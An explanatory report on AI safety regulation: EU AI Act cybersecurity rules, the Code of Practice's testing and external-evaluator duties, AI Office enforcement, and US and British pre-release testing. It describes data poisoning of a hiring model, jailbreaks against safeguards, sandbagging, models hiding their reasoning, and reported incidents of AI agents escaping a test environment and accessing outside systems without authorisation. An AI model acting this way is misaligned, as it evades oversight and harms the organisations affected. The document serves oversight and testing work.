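A provider can also show that its system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 with a certificate or statement of conformity under a European cybersecurity certification scheme. If the scheme is cited in the Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

The other route is through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act must cover the Article 15 requirements. This route already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus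 added it to the text of the AI Act.

This could save a provider from proving the same thing twice. But a manufacturer could concentrate on ordinary software security, such as passwords and updates, and neglect attacks on the model. The European Commission's *Recital 77* text addresses this risk by stating that the risk assessment "should consider" data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Neither route covers the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

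### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for the uses in Annex III. It postponed the sections of the Act on classification, requirements and providers' duties, including the duty to undergo the conformity assessment. It did not postpone the section containing Article 43. Providers of systems listed in Annex III therefore have until 2 December 2027 to complete the assessment, and providers of AI in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

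Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that releases its hiring software in November 2027 could then keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

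### Example: a company that screens job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants. It trained its own model on 400,000 past applications and employers' later ratings of the people they hired. Some of these records came from customers, so an attacker could have tampered with them. For example, a training academy might have used a customer's account to upload fake records in which everyone with its certificate was rated an excellent employee. The model could then learn to favour applicants who hold that certificate.

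The company's filter removed 3,000 duplicate or improbable records before training. To test the filter, staff created 500 fake profiles and mixed them into a copy of the data. It missed 40 of them, or 8%, which is below the 10% limit the company had set in advance.

Hiring falls under internal control, so the company assesses all this itself. Its filter could support some of the necessary documents better than others:

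| Document | What the filter and its test can support | What the company still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Data-management procedures | A description of the filter and when staff run it | How staff investigate and resolve alarms |
| Data-governance records | The cleaning steps and the number of records removed | The origin of the data, and checks for bias and gaps |
| Test records | The 8% miss rate and the 10% limit | Attacks on the finished system |
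| Technical documentation | One measure against data poisoning | Measures against the other attacks in Article 15(5) |
| Instructions for customers | Little, because they concern the whole system | The level of cybersecurity that the company tested |
| Declaration of conformity | Part of the grounds for signing | Grounds for every other requirement |

Suppose a market surveillance authority asks the company to demonstrate conformity. It might first ask how many poisoned records remain in the training data. The company does not know, because the 8% figure comes from fake profiles its own staff wrote, and the academy may have written more convincing ones. If the filter missed most of the academy's profiles, the company could not tell from the filter's log or the test.

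The authority might then ask whether any poison changed the model. To find out, the company could give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in a certificate and compare the rankings. This would work for certificates the company thought to test, but the company could easily overlook the academy's.

A third question is what happens when an applicant hides instructions in a CV. The filter ran only before training, so it does not check new applications. It also cannot show whether someone could extract former applicants' personal details from the model. If the company had started from a model that another developer trained, the authority could also ask about poisoning in that model, and the company's filter would not have checked that model's training data.

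The authority could also ask whose records the filter removed. The filter may remove records of people with foreign qualifications or unusual careers because they look improbable, which could make the training data less representative. The test with 500 fake profiles measured only how many of them the filter missed, so the company would need to examine the 3,000 removed records to answer.

Finally, the authority could ask why the company considered a miss rate of 10% acceptable. The company could not use the test result to justify this limit, because it chose the limit before running the test. It would have to show how much harm the missed records could do, for example by training a model on data that contained 40 fake profiles and measuring how far the rankings changed.

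## European law for the most capable models: reports and external evaluators

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, attack them in tests and document the results. Unlike the makers of high-risk systems, these developers do not sign a declaration of conformity for their models. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model and usually have to let outside evaluators test a new flagship model before release.

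### Which models pose systemic risk

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes large models that generate text, images, audio or video as typical general-purpose models because they can do many different tasks. Such models pose systemic risk if their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

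The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

100 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens × 6 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

A model of this size is just over the threshold. Its developer has to notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. This is useful because computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on virology papers might give more help with a biological weapon than a large one trained on novels.

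In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), name four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing control of a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

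Signatories also have to look for other risks, for example to privacy or public mental health.

### What Article 55 requires

The first duty in Article 55 is to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model and its infrastructure.

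The article does not specify who should carry out the adversarial testing. Recital 114, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. On the wording of the Act alone, a developer could argue that its own red team was enough. Lawmakers also did not specify how many attacks to try or what result would be acceptable.

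These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

### The Code's legal status and its signatories

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways.

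Signing the Code protects a developer less than following a harmonised standard. Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity, whereas Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55, providers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for these duties exists.

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so it has little relevance to many of the 21. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

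Companies that do not sign the code of practice must still comply with Article 55, by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A non-signatory that tested its model with its own red team and no outside evaluators would not have broken a promise, but it would need to persuade the Commission that its tests were adequate. The Commission would probably compare them with what signatories do.

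### Filters count as mitigations if they withstand attack

Measure 5.1 of the chapter requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks (further training meant to remove the model's refusals).

Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of mitigations, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data" and "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". Signatories can therefore present both kinds of filter as mitigations, but they do not have to use either if other measures keep the risks acceptable.

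The example given for data filtering concerns training examples in which a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer, since a model that learned from these might conceal its reasoning too. Data poisoning appears in two other places. Appendix 4.4 lists checking training data for tampering as a security mitigation against sabotage, and a signatory that omits these checks has to achieve the same objective in another way. Measure 3.1 also suggests reviewing training data for poisoning to gather information about risks. One filter could therefore serve as a safety mitigation, a security mitigation and a source of information.

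None of the eight examples is a scan of the finished model for backdoors, although the list ends with "other emerging safety mitigations". A developer could also include such a scan in its evaluation of the model.

Whether a mitigation is appropriate depends partly on how the developer releases the model. People who download the weights can run the model without the classifiers on the developer's servers, so the developer would have to rely more on measures that affect the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from its training data.

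The chapter sets no maximum miss rate for a filter. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define their own measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and justify how they decide which risks are acceptable. They must add a safety margin in case people get round the mitigations. They may release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

### The quality of the developer's own tests

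A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model. Between full assessments, it can use lighter tests, including automated ones, at points it chooses in advance. Unlike the evaluations in the full assessment, these lighter tests do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

Appendix 3 first requires scientific rigour, which Samwald and colleagues divide into three qualities:

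- **Internal validity:** the results are accurate for the test itself. Testers might use a large enough sample, for example, and keep the test questions out of the training data.
- **External validity:** the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A miss rate that testers measured only on requests in careful English, for example, could have internal validity but poor external validity.

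Testers must also make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They might train the model further, connect it to other software or improve their prompts. Their methods must at least match those of people who might misuse the model. For example, a few hours of questions in a chat window would not be enough if a criminal group could spend a month adapting the model for cyber-attacks. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can because it is being evaluated.

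Appendix 3.3 requires a developer to test a mitigation more thoroughly the more it relies on that mitigation when deciding that a risk is acceptable. Suppose one company's model cannot give useful help with nerve agents even without safeguards, while another's can, and a classifier blocks the dangerous answers. The second company has to test its classifier much more thoroughly because its case for release depends on it.

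Testers must consider whether a mitigation works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely it is to become less effective. A classifier might pass every test before release and then fail against a jailbreak published a week later.

Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Suggested qualifications are three years of work in a relevant field or a relevant PhD. Teams should have adequate computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation, for most risks and methods.

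### The Model Report

The signatory sets out its evidence in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions this justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation. It must also compare the risks with mitigations in place to those of the fully elicited model. This comparison is especially useful for judging a detection pipeline. For example, a model without safeguards might complete 60 of 100 tasks that would help someone make a biological weapon. With its classifiers on, it might complete 2 when testers ask directly and 18 when they use jailbreaks.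 A report that gave only the first two figures would make the classifiers look better than they are. Measure 5.1 requires robustness under attack, so the report also needs the third figure.

The developer must describe every safety mitigation, how each one meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations, such as a filter working poorly in some languages. Another possible limitation, according to Samwald and colleagues, is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of it harder to identify.

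Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the AI Office see what the testers asked and whether the scoring was sensible, but five samples are far too few to check a filter's miss rate. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the chance that five random samples contain no misses is 0.9^5, or 59%. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. It can ask for more samples, and the signatory must then supply enough.

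Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. If no outside evaluator took part, the signatory must explain which exemption applied.

A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. The report is therefore not a request for permission to release the model, and the AI Office may first read it after the public has started using the model.

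A signatory must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification for release, such as a major incident or a large change in the model's abilities. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Incident reports must also cover any failure or circumvention of mitigations that contributed to the incident, so a detection pipeline's failures can become part of the regulator's evidence about the pipeline.

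### Internal assurance

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility inside the company for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that the processes are adequate.

The chapter describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy the measure. The executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. A different person or committee, such as a head of internal audit, reports to the board or a similar body on whether the company's processes are adequate. An internal audit team supports this work, with external assurance "as appropriate".

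For instance, an internal auditor might discover that the red team tested an older version of the classifier than the company released. This would be valuable, but the assessment would still be first-party because the auditor is an employee. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for developers, focuses on Measure 8.1 because that part of the commitment most needs clarification.

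The rules on cybersecurity give internal staff a similar role. Appendix 4.5 calls for outside validation of security mitigations if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A developer with a strong security team could therefore argue that it needs no outside review of how well it protects its weights, but it would have a weaker argument against outside evaluation of the model's capabilities.

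### When outside evaluators must test the model

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own evaluations. There are two exemptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.
2. The signatory fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it identifies. It then has to take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

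An independent external evaluator must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and appropriate information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need.

The first exemption depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The signatory must know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

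The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory can disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.
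3. The signatory knows of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model could often use this exemption. But if the company also removed the flagship's input filter, the smaller model could fail the third condition despite being less capable.

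The test applies to one risk at a time. A new model might score higher than its predecessor on hacking but no higher on biology. The developer would then need outside evaluators for cyber-attacks but could claim an exemption for biological weapons.

The reference model does not need to have had an outside evaluation. An older model can qualify because it was already on the market in July 2025, even if only its developer tested it for the risk in question. Small improvements could also accumulate if each new model became the reference for the next, although the ban on ignoring other signs of higher risk should limit this.

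After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption also applies to the access requirement.

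### Objections to compulsory outside evaluation

Developers can object that the Code demands more than the law does, since Recital 114 mentions internal testing as an option. Supporters can reply that the Code is voluntary and that a company can choose another way to comply. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the AI Office also links outside evaluation to the Act itself, calling outside evaluators "a key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risks under Article 55.

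Another objection is that there are too few qualified evaluators. If every large developer needed them at the same time, releases could be delayed for months. The think tank interface acknowledged that the field was still young, but recommended third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody suitable. It argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. Appendix 3.5 also mentions a search of 20 business days, or four weeks, but only as an example of sufficient effort.

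Trade secrets and security are a more serious problem. An evaluator with access to a model that has no safeguards could leak dangerous answers or help someone steal the weights. Samwald and colleagues recognise that deeper access can create security risks, and the Code requires secure evaluations, confidentiality agreements and background checks to address them. To help developers feel able to share information with evaluators, interface proposed that the AI Office accredit them.

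Restricting access can also make external tests less informative. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on outside assessment, says that most such tests amount to asking a machine whether it is safe, and compares this to doing biology without a microscope. An evaluator who can only query a model through a classifier may be unable to tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or the classifier is blocking the answers. The Code allows for access to a model's internal workings, but only "as appropriate", so evaluators may have to negotiate for it.

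The AI Office has begun developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and suggested clarifications on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its replies in October but described them as its current views, which may change.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

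The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to act on its behalf:

- **Requests for information:** according to the European Commission's *Article 91* text, it can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Refusing such a request can lead to a fine by itself, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reported.
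- **Evaluations:** under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, it can test a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this.
- **Measures:** the European Commission's *Article 93* text allows requests to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a systemic risk has to follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern.
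- **Fines:** the maximum is the same as for most breaches of the high-risk rules, €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how evaluations work. The Commission can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the developer's employees have. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

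The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This prevents the developer from learning which attacks the evaluators used and adjusting its classifier to block those attacks. It may also make it harder to test the part of the pipeline that looks for patterns of misuse across an account, which usually needs a log of what the user did.

In practice, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It uses its formal powers if these discussions do not resolve its concerns.

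The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

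The requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

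On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

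Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The AI Office has the legal power to verify them, but as far as is known, it has so far enforced the rules only by asking questions, which developers answer with their own evidence.

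### What the Code accepts from a self-run pipeline

A signatory can use its own pipeline as a mitigation and test it with its own staff. But the pipeline's log of blocked items is not enough, because Appendix 3 requires tests of how well mitigations work, including under attack. The table gives one suitable test for each part of a pipeline.

| Part of the pipeline | Role it can have under the Code | A test that would support it |
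|---|---|---|
| Filter on training data | Safety mitigation, and a check for tampering | Try to elicit the knowledge or behaviour that the filter should have prevented |
| Scan of the finished model | Part of an evaluation, or an emerging mitigation | Plant backdoors in copies of the model and count how many the scan finds |
| Classifier on inputs and outputs | Safety mitigation | Attack the model with the classifier on, then repeat the tasks with it off |
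| Monitoring of user accounts | Part of monitoring after release | Simulate a user who spreads a harmful project over many harmless-looking requests |

For a new flagship model, the signatory will usually need outside evaluators in addition to these internal tests, unless its search for them fails. The outside evaluators must evaluate the model for the systemic risk in line with Appendix 3, which covers both the model's abilities and its mitigations, but Appendix 3.5 does not clearly require them to test the pipeline. A developer might ask them to measure what the model can do without safeguards and have its own team test its classifier.

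The Model Report would show this division of work because it must describe the evaluations and include any available reports from the external evaluators. If the developer relied on the classifier to justify release, the AI Office could then ask for more samples from the internal tests or run its own evaluation of the model and classifier.

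## Testing by governments before release

The AI Office can evaluate a model even if its developer objects. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain test new models before release by agreement with developers, and tell them what they found. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a second American scheme, led by security agencies and limited to models with advanced hacking abilities.

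### How a government test works

The developer and the government body first sign an agreement, which usually covers a series of models. When a new model is nearly ready, the developer gives the testers access to it, for example through a private version of the online service its customers use.

Under CAISI's 2026 agreements, developers may supply testers with non-public versions of models that have "reduced or removed safeguards", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in a database of technology policy. Testers can then find out whether a model that normally refuses to plan an attack on a power station can plan one.

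Testers may ask the model technical questions, give it hacking exercises on a closed network, or try to get round its safeguards. They often give the same tasks to older models, because a score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing that last year's best model scored 35%.

The developer then receives the results privately. When the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced its first agreements in August 2024, it planned to give companies feedback on possible safety improvements and to work closely with its British counterpart. The public may or may not see a summary later.

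CAISI and the AI Security Institute set no pass mark and issue no certificates, whereas a notified body in the EU can refuse to issue one. A developer could release a model the day after hearing that its filter is easy to defeat. Even if it acted on every finding, it would have no official statement that the model is secure. It could truthfully claim only that government testers examined a particular version for a particular length of time and reported certain problems.

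### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards, and research on the abilities and security of frontier models. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding such models.

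NIST has counted more than 40 evaluations by CAISI. An evaluation is not an approval of the model, and CAISI has published reports on only some of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the total how often testers attacked a developer's safeguards or how often those attacks succeeded.

CAISI doesn't need the developer's agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But a government can test a model this way only after its weights are released, when the developer can no longer fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

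### The British institute

The AI Security Institute also tests models before and after release with developers' cooperation. It studies the models' abilities in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking, and has a team that attacks their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

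The institute also measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, so the previous finding does not show that safeguards are hopeless.

The institute's measure suits a test without a pass mark, because it shows whether a pipeline is improving even if every version eventually fails. Ten minutes of work would deter hardly anyone, and seven hours of expert work might stop a curious amateur but probably not a well-organised group. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it in seconds. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and one kind of misuse, so a developer could not use it to show that its filter against hacking requests had improved.

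### Tests of capability and tests of safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the model do what its developer has tried to prevent. The American and British institutes carried out both kinds of test together in late 2024, before the release of two models.

American testers found that OpenAI's o1, one of the models tested before release, solved 45% of a public set of hacking challenges, while the best of the comparison models solved 35%. From this capability result, OpenAI learned that o1 was somewhat better at hacking than earlier models, but not whether a criminal could get its help.

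The other model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, which defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. The British testers also used jailbreaks of their own and reported that they could routinely get round the safeguards. Anthropic learned that its safeguards were weak against known attacks, but the tests did not show how much damage the answers could do.

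A developer needs both results to judge its pipeline. As under the EU's Code of Practice, the case for release depends more heavily on the classifier when the unprotected model is more dangerous. A capability test with the safeguards off can therefore show how much the developer is relying on its classifier, but not whether the classifier works well enough to justify it.

The two tests are also informative about different parts of a pipeline:

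| Part of the pipeline | Capability test with safeguards off | Attack with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on training data | Whether the model still has the knowledge that the filter was meant to remove | Less, because a classifier may hide what the model knows |
| Scan for backdoors | Little, unless testers happen to use the trigger | Little, for the same reason |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | How much harm they have to prevent | Whether attackers can get past them, and with how much effort |
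| Monitoring of user accounts | Nothing | Something, but only if the developer monitors the testers' accounts as it would any others |

A developer can switch off a classifier but not a training-data filter, because the filter has already shaped the model's weights. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data, and government biologists then find that the model answers questions about viruses badly even with its classifiers switched off. This is evidence that the filter worked, but it is not conclusive, because the model might have been bad at virology anyway. Comparing it with a model trained on the unfiltered data would help, but few developers would train a large model twice just for a test.

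The last row is a problem because testers behave like persistent criminals. A developer that leaves its normal enforcement on might ban them on the first day. If it exempts their accounts, they can finish the test, but they don't learn whether the monitoring would have caught them.

### What government testers found in 2025

In September 2025, NIST described how CAISI had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. The British institute also took part, and both companies published their own accounts.

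CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. This helped CAISI understand the system, which it attacked after release. It found two vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

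This was a test of security in the first sense, protecting the system and its users from an attacker. The British testers examined security in the second sense by trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then its newest main model. OpenAI gave them unfinished versions of the safeguards, a model that did not refuse requests, internal policies and access to its automated safety monitor's reasoning. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers.

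Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models, some of them not yet released. The testers found several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some of these individually. In one case it decided a patch would not be enough and restructured part of its safeguards.

Both companies had large security teams and had tested these safeguards themselves, so the findings are good evidence that a developer's own tests can miss serious problems. They are weaker evidence of how good the pipelines were afterwards. A dozen reports could mean that the testers found nearly everything or that they ran out of time. Neither institute published a miss rate, and all the accounts came from organisations with some interest in presenting the work as a success.

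The British testers' wide access also limits how far their findings apply to other government tests. They could see from the safety monitor's reasoning why it had let something through, whereas a tester with an ordinary account would see only that it had. Two developers could both say that a government institute had tested their safeguards, even if one had given the testers full access and the other only an ordinary account.

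### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government computers and other important systems. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary framework.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. They consult NIST, the parent body of CAISI, through the commerce secretary, but the section does not name CAISI.

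The agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* observes that the order's approach could signal a move away from the federal government's earlier computing thresholds. A capability benchmark measures danger more directly than a computing threshold like the EU's, but a developer cannot calculate in advance whether a model will meet it. Classifying the benchmark makes this problem worse.

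Keeping the hacking tasks secret still has benefits. If they were public, they could end up in a model's training data, and its score would then partly measure memorization. Publication could also reveal to foreign governments which abilities worried the NSA most.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, although it would be a central concern under the EU's Code of Practice.

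**The voluntary framework.** The order describes three things that developers would be able to do:

1. They can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
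3. They can work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, not the release to the public. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, government access could begin as early as 30 January. The public might get the model weeks after the banks. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered only two would comply with the terms of the order, if not its spirit.

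Early access for partners makes sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A bank that gets the model first can look for flaws in its own systems and repair them before criminals have the same tool. This protects the bank even if the developer's classifiers don't work, but it doesn't improve the classifiers.

Section 3(c) forbids reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the agencies cannot use section 3 to make a developer wait for permission. This limit applies only to section 3. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers they have under other laws.

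Section 3 does not require anyone to test a developer's safeguards. The order also does not specify whether the benchmark measures a model with its safeguards on or off. If the NSA tested a model through its classifiers, a strict filter on hacking requests might keep the score below the threshold. The model would then not be designated, even though anyone who defeated the filter would have a very capable hacking tool. If the NSA tested the model without its classifiers, they would not affect the designation. The order's reference to the capabilities of "AI models" better fits testing without safeguards.

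### The framework that nobody outside can read

The government did some testing before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

On 3 August the White House said the framework was final. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the text, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

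People who had expected to see the document objected early. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The distinction is sensible, because the hacking tasks lose value if developers can study them, while rules about who gets access and for how long would work just as well if published. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving.

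Another complaint was about fairness between companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework at first applied to closed models, but The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending it to open ones.

The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the government has set up its process without legislation or outside oversight. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration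 then declined to produce the key documents.

The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It had to supply an index, though, and the index is informative:

- **The framework** is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026.
- **A draft executive order** from May, also seven pages long, is the record that the government cites on its legal authority for the scheme.
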